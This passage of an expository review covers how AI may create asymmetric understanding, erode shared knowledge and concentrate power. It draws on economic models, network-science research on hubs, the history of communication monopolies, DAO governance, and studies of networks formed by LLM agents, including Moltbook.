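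He defines understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a phenomenon if their picture of it gives an answer that is "invariant to any further correct microfoundation", meaning that more accurate detail about the underlying causes would not change the answer beyond some agreed tolerance. The question must also specify the changes under which the answer has to hold. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and a deeper account of how it works, which arrived only in 1971, did not change how doctors prescribed it. By this definition, society already understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it. That understanding held because aspirin's effects are stable and the drug does not adapt to the people who study it.

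Understanding is asymmetric when one party understands how the other will respond in the situations that matter, but the other's best available model of the first is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier's example is a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry ended once the commentators had worked out the move's logic.

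In asymmetric understanding, one party does not know how the other decides, and the other's way of deciding may not translate into any terms the first party uses. The used-car buyer in Akerlof's market lacks only information, because she and the seller agree on what a sound car is and a mechanic's report would tell her what she needs to know. Two bond traders who disagree about the next interest-rate decision likewise mean the same thing by a rise. A system can be hard to explain without creating this asymmetry. One that behaves erratically understands nothing, and when two trading programs cannot read each other, the lack of understanding is mutual.

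More disclosure may not help, because engineers can record everything that happens inside a neural network and still be unable to reliably explain why it made a particular decision. If they ask the model for its reasons, they get another output, which may not describe the computation behind the first. Requiring a person to approve large trades gives the courts somebody to hold liable, but that person approves blindly if she cannot follow the model's reasoning.

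Disclosure by the weaker side can even do harm. A central bank explains its policy so that markets can anticipate it, but if traders' AI systems understand the bank far better than it understands them, they can use its predictability to manoeuvre it into a rescue. Keeping the policy secret would offer little protection, because the systems could infer it from the bank's past behaviour. Brunnermeier concludes that the bank could reliably remain unpredictable only by making truly random choices within announced limits. The bank would also learn less from prices, because it has to know how traders' information got into bond prices to read them for news about the economy, whereas Hayek's users of tin could respond to a higher price without knowing its cause.

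His main structural remedy is to divide financial markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast orders dominated by AI. If the second failed, people could go on trading in the first and would still have the skill to do so. A regulator could then switch off AI trading without halting everything, a threat that would not be credible if AI systems supplied nearly all the liquidity. The divided market would be less efficient in ordinary times. He also favours strict, simple rules over finely tuned ones, because a cleverer opponent finds more to exploit in a complicated rule. Such rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and he calls this a retreat.

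He would also ideally allow no AI model onto the market until the supervisor had a more capable one. This would protect people from private firms by making a public body the best-informed party, which is in tension with the worry about centralised control.

The scenario requires that AI systems understand people well enough to predict how they will respond to new situations, and that people remain unable to translate how the systems decide into terms they can understand. Brunnermeier's main support for the first condition is that developers train models on much of what humanity has written. AlphaGo is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Go has fixed rules and financial markets do not. Like Nottingham, Brunnermeier thinks that what providers learn from their users can attract more use. He does not estimate how strong this feedback is, and he lists measuring the gap in understanding as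 future work.

The gap would also exist between an AI system and its own operator. The operator of Anna's platform knows what the platform has learned about her and can decide how to use it. A bank whose trading system outperforms everyone in ways they do not understand may not understand the system either, in which case their loss of understanding does not give the bank control.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

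An operator's advantage could also grow because everyone else learns less. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) observe that a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work in general and what is specific to her patient. In their model, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

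A person's effort to learn produces both specific and general knowledge. She makes the effort for the specific knowledge, which benefits her directly. The general knowledge is a by-product that everyone shares, and she gets almost nothing for producing it. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault wants to repair his own system, and a public explanation of the fault would mostly help strangers. In the basic model, AI gives specific advice that adds nothing to general knowledge. This advice improves people's decisions today, so they rationally put less effort into learning, and the community gains less general knowledge.

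General knowledge also goes out of date. Its precision in the next period, *X*′, is given by 1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *D*, where *X* is its current precision, *E* is the community's total effort, *k* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and *D* is how far the world shifts in each period. Whether knowledge can collapse depends on whether the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above or below 4.

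The 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the reward for that effort when little general knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain a small stock is proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, because specific knowledge is useful only when the general knowledge is right. If the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the former effort. With an elasticity of 3, people still supply about 35% of the former effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they supply about 18%, so it shrinks further.

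Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge gradually loses it all. One that starts with plenty can keep it, provided that the AI's advice is not too accurate. Past a certain threshold of accuracy, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point. Below 4, general knowledge does not collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still leaves the community with less of it in the long run. In both cases, moderately accurate advice can make people better off overall, while very accurate advice makes them worse off.

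An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues offer no estimate for any real field, and they expect a lower figure where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also false in some areas. AI systems already make discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in formal proofs. When the model allows for this, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still lowers it. But Brunnermeier, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, notes that a verified proof adds nothing to what people collectively understand if no mathematician can absorb it.

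Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as evidence that shared knowledge has already suffered. Activity there fell as people turned to AI for help. Another study found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings fit the first half of the mechanism, in which people contribute less. They do not show that programmers now know less, and a site can also lose visitors because many of its questions were routine.

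The proposed remedy is for a regulator to add noise to the AI's advice. If people's knowledge had already declined, the regulator would first withhold the advice entirely until they had rebuilt that knowledge. Anyone able to degrade the advice that everyone receives would hold a good deal of centralised control. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn also protect against collapse, without making anyone's advice worse.

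### Cheap expertise and loyal assistants

AI can also take away an informed party's advantage. A buyer whose AI assistant can list a particular car's common faults and suggest which questions to ask is in a much better position than the buyer in Akerlof's model. Brunnermeier expects AI to offer everyone the kind of personal financial advice that has mostly gone to the wealthy.

There is some evidence that people gain knowledge or ability from AI systems. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors in which AI helped customer-service agents at a large firm by giving them background on the problems they were handling. Brunnermeier cites research showing that Go players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo's victory, so people learned at least some of what the machine had found. However, Acemoglu and colleagues also cite work in which radiologists often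 misinterpreted an AI system's recommendations.

All of this concerns the information gap between laypeople and experts, or between people and the AI system. A conversation can narrow that gap while widening a separate one between the user and the operator. To get good advice about a mortgage, a person has to describe her income, debts and plans, so the operator learns about her while she learns about mortgages.

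Whether that harms her depends on whose interests the assistant serves. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes that assistants should owe their users the kind of duty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Designers of a loyal assistant would remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommending products whose sellers pay the operator, and tell the user plainly about any that remained. They would also let users or auditors see the assistant's objectives. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosing conflicts is enough, because companies would bury the disclosures in terms of use that nobody reads, or people would dismiss them as they dismiss privacy notices.

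They think that loyalty could be profitable, because people who trust an assistant tell it more and so get better help. They also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, an assistant helps a double-booked user by delaying the other guest's plane. They answer that a loyal assistant should give other people the weight that its user would give them, with some hard limits. They concede that bad people would still use loyal assistants for bad ends.

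A duty of loyalty governs how an operator uses what it knows, but the operator still has that knowledge, and a new owner or a government might later want it for something else. Somebody also has to check that the assistant is loyal. Outsiders could catch crude favouritism by sending the same shopping request many times and counting how often the operator's own products come up. Subtler influence would be harder to detect, partly for Brunnermeier's reasons and partly because AI companies decide much of what outsiders can inspect. Some assistants would also be better than others that are equally loyal, and the market experiment Project Deal tested this difference.

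### Bargaining over information as a group

Anna and Ben lost out because they dealt with the platform separately. If they had negotiated together, they would have compared its offer with their total loss and wanted at least 2.38 between them. The platform stood to gain only 1.19, so it could not have bought their data.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose collective bargaining for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users. They argue that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit. For information, that cost is close to zero, so producers struggle to earn a return, and those with the capital to exploit it on a large scale collect most of its value. Organisations representing many producers would negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted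 uses and reporting, while their members would try to stop the companies from training on their work without a deal.

The idea has considerable merit for new work. An AI company cannot infer a future investigation from old newspapers, so journalists have something to withhold. Payment would also directly address the problem in the knowledge-collapse model, where people produce too little general knowledge because nobody pays them for it.

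It is weaker as a protection for personal data. If Ben stays out of the group and sells, the platform still learns 32% of what it wanted to know about Anna. To prevent this, a group would have to include most of the people who resemble its members, even those who don't mind sharing and have the least reason to join. The group could do nothing about data that companies already hold.

Vincent and colleagues warn that competition authorities might treat the groups as cartels, and they ask governments for an explicit exemption. The groups would also need a reasonable estimate of what their data is worth to a model, and the methods for estimating this need more research. Vincent and colleagues think regulation alone would not be enough because it is too exposed to AI companies' political influence. They doubt that open models would be enough either, because profiting from them still takes capital.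 They do not test whether bargaining would work, and they acknowledge in a footnote that organised labour can form an unhealthy cartel. A body that negotiated for every journalist in a country would have considerable power over what AI systems could learn from the news, and its members would need some way of removing its leaders.

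## Why growing networks form hubs, and the record of past networks

The economic models start with a centre already in place, such as a headquarters, an insurer or a platform. Network scientists have tried to explain how a few members become far better connected than the rest when everyone follows the same rule. Their best-known answer is preferential attachment. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), versions of the idea go back to Udny Yule, Herbert Simon and Derek de Solla Price, but two physicists made it famous.

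Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, found similarly lopsided patterns in the links between web pages, among film actors who had appeared together, and in the power grid of the western United States. They proposed a model in which a newcomer joins at each step and makes *m* links to existing members. It picks them at random, but a member with twice as many links is twice as likely to be picked.

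### The arithmetic of arriving early

After *t* steps, newcomers have made *mt* links. Each link has two ends, so the members' link counts add up to 2*mt*. A member with *k* links gets any particular new link with probability *k*/(2*mt*), and since each step brings *m* of them, it gains *k*/(2*t*) links per step on average. When the network grows by 1%, the member's count therefore grows by about half a percent. A count that always grows at half the network's rate is proportional to the square root of the network's size, so a member that joined at step *s* with *m* links has, at step *t*, about

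*k* = *m*√(*t*/*s*).

In a network of a million nodes, the 100th to arrive has about 100*m* links, the 10,000th has about 10*m*, and the latest has *m*. The 100th node can have this many links simply because it arrived early, even if it is no better than the others.

The members with more than *k* links are those that joined before step *m*²*t*/*k*², so they make up a fraction *m*²/*k*² of the network. The fraction with exactly *k* links is therefore about 2*m*²/*k*³, which makes members with ten times as many links a thousand times rarer. A distribution that falls as a fixed power of *k* is a power law, and researchers call a network that has one "scale-free".

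Barabási and Albert also tried each rule alone. If the network grows but newcomers link to members at random, the 100th arrival in a million ends up with only about 10*m* links. If the membership is fixed and new links favour popular members, hubs appear at first, but eventually everyone has a link to everyone else.

The formula also implies that the basic model produces many hubs rather than one centre, and fairly little concentration. The earliest 1% of members hold 10% of all link ends. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one member has everything), is one third, which is lower than the usual figure for incomes in the United States. In a network of a million members, the first holds about 0.05% of the link ends, and its share shrinks as the network grows.

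A growing network forms a single centre only if popularity attracts newcomers more than proportionally, so that a member with twice as many links is more than twice as likely to get the next one. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz showed in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000) that one member then ends up linked to nearly all the others. Predicting a single centre in a particular network therefore requires measuring how strongly popularity attracts new links there.

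### Why newcomers prefer hubs

Hubs can form even when newcomers don't know who is popular. Vazquez (2026) points out in *Local network growth* that a simple local rule is enough. Suppose someone new to a town asks a random resident for the name of a friend, then gets to know that friend. Fifty residents could name a person with fifty friends, but only one could name a person with one friend, so the newcomer tends to meet the well-connected. Nobody sees the whole network or intends to create a hub, so this is good support for the idea that hubs can arise from a structural force.

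Newcomers may also link to hubs to save time, as the communication scholar Sorin Adam Matei suggested in a post that Communications of the ACM republished. Members of any network have to spend some of their time finding out what everyone else is doing. In a network shaped like a fishing net, news travels from neighbour to neighbour, and every member on the way has to handle it. As the net grows, its members could end up spending all their time passing on messages. A hub can collect the news once and send everyone the same summary, which saves each member work. Matei described this as an idea still to be tested, and he thought that even a highly centralised network would eventually reach a size at which the work of keeping up stopped its growth.

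The software designer Gordon Brander combines many such reasons in his essay *Centralization is inevitable*. People can keep track of only so many brands, so they trust a few big banks. Large cloud providers have lower unit costs. Running a reliable server at home is difficult, so people move to the servers that stay up. Gnutella, an early file-sharing network without a centre, searched badly once it had tens of thousands of users, and designers of such systems turned to "supernodes", which were hubs. Brander concludes that anyone who forces a network to stay flat is likely to lose to a rival that lets hubs form.

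In the essay's subtitle, Brander adds that decentralisation is "right behind it". He describes a cycle in which a network grows, consolidates around hubs, becomes fragile and collapses when a shock removes a few of them. His source for the collapse is Jain and Krishna's computer model of evolution, which can't show how long the cycle would take in a human network. Five years and two centuries would both fit the essay, but people living under the hubs would experience them very differently.

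### Testing the theory against real networks

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 sets of network data and found that only 4% met their strictest standard for a scale-free network. Many researchers had believed for about twenty years that most large networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset fitted a power law, the pattern that defines a scale-free network, to the best-connected members of each network, where it had the best chance of fitting, and compared it with four other curves. They found no evidence of a power law, even indirect, in 49% of the networks. A log-normal curve, which can also have a long tail of hubs, fitted at least as well in 88% of cases. In the 2018 preprint of the study, none of the 145 social networks showed strong evidence of a power law, though 28% of the technological networks did.

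Other researchers disputed the result. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that a network's limited size can hide an underlying power law, and Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that adjusting some terminology would remove much of the controversy. The measurements are also sensitive to the fitting method. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 sequences of link counts from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 10.6% of them, two standard methods disagreed about whether the spread of link counts would stay finite in an indefinitely large network. For one network of physics co-authors, the fitted exponent ranged from about 3 to about 6 depending on how many members the threshold search could include.

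Most of this dispute matters little for centralised control, because a log-normal network can also have enormous hubs. *Capability centrality* (2026), which analyses 40 real networks, treats their skewed link counts as settled even though the power law is not. Broido and Clauset's comparison with an exponential curve is stronger evidence against the idea that hubs are universal. That curve, which has hardly any very large hubs, fit better than the power law in 41% of their networks and worse in 33%. However, more than half of their networks were biological, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often communication networks form hubs.

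In *Winners don't take all*, Pennock, Flake and colleagues (2002) found that links were highly concentrated across the whole web but much less so within many categories of site. They modelled each category by assuming that some new links go to sites in proportion to their popularity and the rest go to sites at random. The share assigned by popularity was 0.99 for publications, 0.75 for health, 0.65 for weddings and 0.38 for photographers. If newcomers in Barabási and Albert's model split their links this way, the 100th of a million arrivals would have about 97*m* links at the publications figure and about 21*m* at the photographers' figure, where *m* is the number of links each newcomer makes.

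People choose a photographer who works nearby and whose style they like, which may be why popularity counts for less there. But the most concentrated category included books and magazines, which makes it the closest to a society's information environment. According to Modeling the Web, Pennock and colleagues' companion site, Amazon had about 500,000 times as many incoming links as a typical site in that category. The researchers also cautioned that a much better newcomer could still become popular quickly, as Google had. These figures are more than twenty years old, and networks of AI agents need to be measured separately.

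### Popularity and the power to command

A link count measures how many others have connected to a member, not how many will do what it wants. For example, an actor who has appeared with a thousand others cannot give them orders. Brander writes that the lopsided distribution gives the biggest hubs a lot of power over the network, but he offers no separate argument for this. A hub's power to command depends mainly on how much others would lose by leaving it, which link counts don't measure.

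Even a hub with that power may be unable to run everything that passes through it. The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby gave the classic reason in his law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

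where *V*(*D*) is the variety of disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of the regulator's responses, *K* the variety that passive buffers absorb, and *V*(*E*) the variety left in whatever the regulator is trying to keep steady. Suppose a ministry faces 64 kinds of local crisis, which is 6 bits of variety. It has 8 possible responses (3 bits), and stockpiles absorb 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, so the ministry will see four different outcomes where it wanted one.

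The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam applied this reasoning to organisations. In a pure hierarchy, people coordinate through a shared boss, so their coordination can be only as complicated as that boss can handle. Bar-Yam (2002), in *Complexity Rising*, concluded that a group under one person's control cannot act in a more complex way than that person. A general can direct a huge army that marches in step, but a planner will fail to feed a city where thousands of shops and restaurants each want different things every day. Bar-Yam thought this explained both the fall of the Soviet system and the turn to teams in Western companies. He expected networks without a controller to replace hierarchies as societies became more complex.

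In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's retail evidence, however, headquarters took over more decisions as shops' stock became more varied. The limit can also affect local control. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) restated Ashby's law to apply separately to small and large scales. A national education policy fails if every town has different needs, but separate city policies also fail if the cities have to regulate one company that operates in all of them. They stress that enough variety is necessary for good control but does not guarantee it, because the regulator can still choose the wrong response.

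Ashby's law also concerns only the differences that matter to the controller. A ministry that wants every child to learn well has to respond to every child, but one that only wants to keep a subject out of schools can send them all the same order. And a controller can reduce the variety it faces. Bar-Yam notes that a central food planner would have to limit a city to a few products in a few stores. The law therefore gives reason to expect that a centre will govern badly, or will make people more alike so that it can govern them, but not that it will be unable to hold power.

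### Whether AI raises the limit

Bar-Yam's limit was the complexity of a single human being, because every hierarchy he considered had a human at the top. AI systems can follow thousands of shops at once and respond to each differently, so a centre that uses them can deal with more situations. Bar-Yam had considered using a computer program to allocate a country's oil, but thought the difficulty of getting data in and out would often rule this out. Tills, sensors and recorded conversations have since made data easier to collect, which weakens his objection.

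The human controller's own capacity has not grown, though. A chief executive with a million AI agents can still understand and decide only so much in a day. If she sets broad criteria and leaves the details to the agents, the organisation can act in more varied ways than she could alone, but she no longer decides most of what it does. She still controls the outline if the agents follow her criteria, but she may be unable to tell when they don't.

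Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only variety in what it will do helps it control anything. If an operator's model could write a million different answers on a sensitive subject, but the operator instructs it to handle that subject in one approved way, the operator has only one response. Other people's use of AI also increases the variety that the operator faces. Bar-Yam argued that organisations are a large part of one another's environment, so each becomes harder to manage as the rest become more capable. If an operator's variety and its rivals' variety both grow by 10 bits, the operator is no closer to controlling them. AI would therefore help a centre most when its systems are much better than everyone else's.

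### Telegraph, telephone and radio

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu described a pattern in American communications. A new medium begins with hobbyists and small firms, then a company or a cartel closes it to others, and after some decades an invention or the government opens it again.

By 1866, the telegraph company Western Union had absorbed its two main rivals. The Associated Press sent news to papers across the country over Western Union's wires. In Wu's account of the disputed presidential election of 1876, the Associated Press favoured the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, and Western Union let his side see the Democrats' telegrams. If that is right, one hub gave its owners influence over what newspapers printed and one-sided knowledge of their opponents' plans. Hayes won by a single electoral vote, and historians cite several other causes for his victory.

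The telephone eventually displaced the telegraph, and the Bell company at first controlled it through patents. Western Union had built its own telephone business but gave it up in 1879 to settle a patent suit by Bell. When Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 they served about half of American telephones. AT&T, which had become Bell's parent company, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T promised to connect the independents and sell its stake in Western Union. In return, the government left AT&T's system largely intact, and regulators protected its monopoly for decades.

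AT&T used that position to forbid its customers to attach anything to their telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear. The federal regulator sided with AT&T, and a court didn't overrule that decision until 1956. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect in 1984, seven decades after the promise of 1913.

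Radio shows the influence of law most clearly, because different countries had the same technology but regulated it differently. In the early 1920s the United States had hundreds of small stations, many of them owned by colleges, churches and amateurs. In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress had created the year before, reassigned frequencies in favour of powerful commercial stations, and two companies' networks soon dominated. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made one of those companies, NBC, sell one of its two networks, which became ABC. Britain gave the BBC a legal monopoly of television until 1955 and of radio until 1973. In both countries, government decisions about who could transmit did at least as much to create the hubs as listeners' preferences.

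Wu's cases count against permanent lock-in, since all of these concentrations ended or loosened. But he chose them to illustrate a pattern, nearly all of them are American, and the owners involved had to deal with courts and elections they did not control. The delays were long enough to cover most of a working life.

### Email and the web

The engineers who designed email and the web tried to avoid hubs by publishing open standards that anyone could implement. As Nottingham's account of spam showed, that didn't stop a few large providers from dominating email. He concludes that standards bodies have limited ability to prevent centralisation, though they can help by making it easier for users to switch. A standard also works only while large companies choose to follow it. Google's chat service exchanged messages with independent servers through an open protocol, but from 2013 the company moved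 its users to a newer service that did not.

Governments have since begun to require what the standards left voluntary. Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rival services that request it. In the United States, a federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in 2025 it ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. That order could weaken the data feedback that Nottingham describes, but it came roughly two decades after Google became the leading search engine.

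### Organisations designed to have no centre

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are a more deliberate attempt to avoid central control. A DAO runs a fund or an online service through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party keeps. Members hold tokens, vote on proposals in proportion to their holdings, and can inspect every vote.

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Across 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the votes cast on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Founders, developers and other insiders could on average decide votes by themselves in 7.54% of 872 DAOs. Power shared among several large holders is thus much more common than outright control by insiders. Trading exchanges also hold large numbers of tokens for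 customers but have never used them to vote, another case of a hub not using its position.

Voter turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. At 6.3% turnout, anyone with slightly more than 3.15% of all possible votes can win. People can also buy or borrow votes, which election law forbids in a democracy. In April 2022 somebody borrowed enough tokens to outvote everyone else in a DAO called Beanstalk, which lost $182 million. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy won a vote to send some of the reserves of Compound, a lending service, to a vault that Humpy controlled, but a settlement cancelled the transfer days later.

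The designers had removed the central office but tied votes to wealth, which was already unequal. The public record of votes did little to correct this, since most members weren't voting. The record also identifies accounts rather than people, and one person may hold several. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could vote for members who lack the time, which would raise turnout. If most members used the same operator's agent, that operator could gain more influence than any holder has now.

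### Printing and Wikipedia

Printing spread without forming a comparable hub. By 1500 there were presses in more than 200 European towns. A reader gained nothing by using the same printer as her neighbours, so the rich-get-richer mechanism was weak. An author banned by one prince could often find a printer in another's territory. A government that wanted a centre could create one by law. An English decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and a London guild helped to enforce it. Parliament let the last licensing act lapse in 1695, and over the following decades printers and newspapers appeared in provincial towns.

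Wikipedia is a hub by any measure of attention, and about 1% of its editors produced about 77% of its content, according to Matei and Brian Britt's *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017). But the site publishes the history of almost every edit, and its licence lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and start another. Copyright law makes this permission enforceable because the foundation that runs the site does not own what the editors have written.

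In 2002 many of the Spanish edition's volunteers used this right because they feared that the site would carry advertising. They took the articles and set up their own encyclopedia, which for a time was larger than the Spanish Wikipedia. The Spanish Wikipedia later overtook it, as one would expect when contributors go where there are already readers. But soon after the volunteers left, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales ruled out advertising, and the site never introduced it.

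## Networks formed by AI agents in simulations and on Moltbook

People and organisations made nearly all the connections in the networks described so far. AI agents now also choose whom to read, consult and answer, and they may choose differently from people. An agent can read far more messages than a person can, so it has less need for a hub that summarises the news. But agents that run on the same model may share its biases and all favour the same member of a network.

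In an early simulation from 2023, Giordano De Marzo and two colleagues had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 decide whom to follow on an artificial social network. Hubs formed, but the most extreme ones arose because the model preferred some names to others. When the researchers renamed the agents to remove this preference, the networks ranged from nearly random to having a more realistic set of hubs. In a paper first posted in 2024, Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan found that language models also preferred well-connected members. In data from real social networks, though, shared contacts and similarity influenced the models' choices more than the number of connections did.

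### Which agents become central

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave each agent one of five short texts that together contained the answer to a question, so it usually had to seek out other agents for the rest. The questions in the first task were about details in old books. In the second task, agents debated questions such as whether language-learning apps can make someone fluent, and a separate AI model compared their final answers with a reference answer.

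The network starts with four agents, two of each type, and no links. Over 100 steps, a program called the administrator adds new agents and pairs agents up. In each pair, one agent writes a message to persuade the other to connect. The receiver decides how much to invest in the link, and can do so by allowing longer messages, more rounds of conversation and more effort on reasoning. The administrator then rescales these amounts so that every step adds the same total to the network. Zhang and Krishnamurthy refer to 100 agents, though the number depends on how many of the steps add one. They measure a type's influence by dividing the total weight of its outgoing links by that of its incoming links.

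When the two types differed only in their underlying model, the stronger model usually had more influence. This was true of GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, of Gemini 3.5 Flash against the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and of a large Llama model against a small one. The size of the gap varied with the task and the pair of models.

Weaker models became central only when they also had different roles from the stronger ones. Zhang and Krishnamurthy assigned the roles through system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. When all agents used the same model, those told to explain had more influence than those told to verify, proponents had more than opponents, and analysts told to be comprehensive had more than those told to be selective. The researchers then gave the stronger Gemini model to the less influential role in each pair, and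 the agents with the weaker model generally still had more influence.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior jobs. The comparison seems a little strong, because explainers are meant to send information and verifiers to receive and check it, so some of the gap may reflect their roles. But the result shows that whoever writes the system prompts can strongly influence which agents become central, even if nobody tells the agents whom to connect with.

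### The part that the protocol builds in

When pairing agents, the administrator is more likely to pick a type that already has more weight in its links, so prominent types get more chances to become more prominent. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this as realistic because no agent can consider every other agent, and showing every agent to all the others would take a lot of resources. However, it means that the effect they are testing for is partly built into their experiment.

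A simplified version of the protocol illustrates the effect of the exposure rule. It assumes that receivers invest twice as much in a message from the stronger model as in one from the weaker. If the administrator picks senders from the two types equally often, the stronger model's messages get two-thirds of the total investment. If half of the picks are split evenly and the other half follow past prominence, its share settles at about 78%. If all of them follow past prominence, its share approaches 100%. But if receivers have no preference, the half-and-half rule leaves both types with 50% in the long run. The exposure rule therefore magnifies receivers' existing preference but does not determine which type receives more investment.

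The administrator picks agents at random within each type, so a popular agent gets no more exposure than an obscure one of the same type. The experiment is good evidence about which type of agent becomes central, but it provides little evidence about whether one agent could dominate.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share eventually settles at a single level, whatever happened early on. The proof requires that receivers' average preferences stay the same, and a sufficient condition is that types with little prominence still get enough exposure. In such a network, an early lead alone would not give a type a lasting advantage, which counts against lock-in. However, a platform that showed only its most popular members would not meet the exposure condition. A version of the model fitted to the agents' decisions predicted the growth of the networks fairly well, with a relative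 squared error of 10% to 13%.

### How true and false claims spread

Once a network had formed, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze its links and let the agents exchange messages for five rounds on each of 50 questions. The share of agents with correct answers rose from round to round when the more central type of agent was also the more reliable one, while the share repeating hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) rose when it was the less reliable one. False claims from central agents reached more of the network than those from agents at the edge, which often went no further. All the agents in these tests ran on the same Gemini model, so this part of the study does not show whether stronger models spread more correct answers.

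The researchers then weakened the links through which the favoured type reached the other. This modestly improved answers when the favoured type was the less reliable one, but gradually made them worse when it was the more reliable one. A designer would therefore need to know which agents are reliable before deciding whether to make influence in a network more equal. The researchers had the correct answers to check against, but the designer of a public forum usually would not.

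### Attention on Moltbook

On Moltbook, researchers could study a much larger network that they had not designed. Moltbook is a forum similar to Reddit, launched on 28 January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people are supposed only to watch. Many of its first members came from the community around OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent. Within a week the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Early posts included scripture for a new religion called Crustafarianism and many cryptocurrency promotions.

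In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) analysed the 15,083 accounts that they found posting or commenting in Moltbook's first twelve days. Upvotes were spread far more unequally across accounts than posts were (Gini coefficients of 0.992 and 0.601), and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes.

The upvote figure is less reliable than it looks because a single post received 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts in the data. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or from some kind of repeated voting, but the site did not show who had voted. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.837, which still indicates a very unequal distribution.

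Comments are a better guide, because each one has a visible author. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions in data up to 2 February. This is close to what simple preferential attachment would produce. In Barabási and Albert's model, the earliest fraction *f* of members receives a share 2√*f* − *f* of all incoming links, which is 53% for the earliest tenth. For the earliest 1% it is 19%, far below the 97% found for upvotes. The match on comments doesn't show that preferential attachment was the cause, since other processes can produce the same share.

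Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) used the largest of these datasets, with 39,924 accounts and 1.54 million comments, in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*. They found a dense core of 343 accounts, 0.9% of the total, each linked to at least 102 others in the core. Removing a random fifth of all accounts left 78% of the network in one connected piece. Removing the fifth that had commented on the most other accounts left only 15%, and removing the fifth that had received comments from the most others left 49%.

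The network therefore depended more on accounts that commented on everybody than on popular ones. One account wrote 120,969 comments, almost 8% of the total. A program can easily post that many comments even if nobody wants to read them, so such an account is technically a hub but may have no influence. Sodano and colleagues also tested for a power law and concluded that the network was not strictly scale-free.

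### Little conversation

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 93.5% of comments received no reply during Moltbook's first three and a half days. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven texts made up 16% of everything on the site. The most active agents mostly interacted with inactive ones, which Holtz describes as a hub-and-spoke pattern. Hou and Ji found the same tendency, even after controlling for how many links each agent had.

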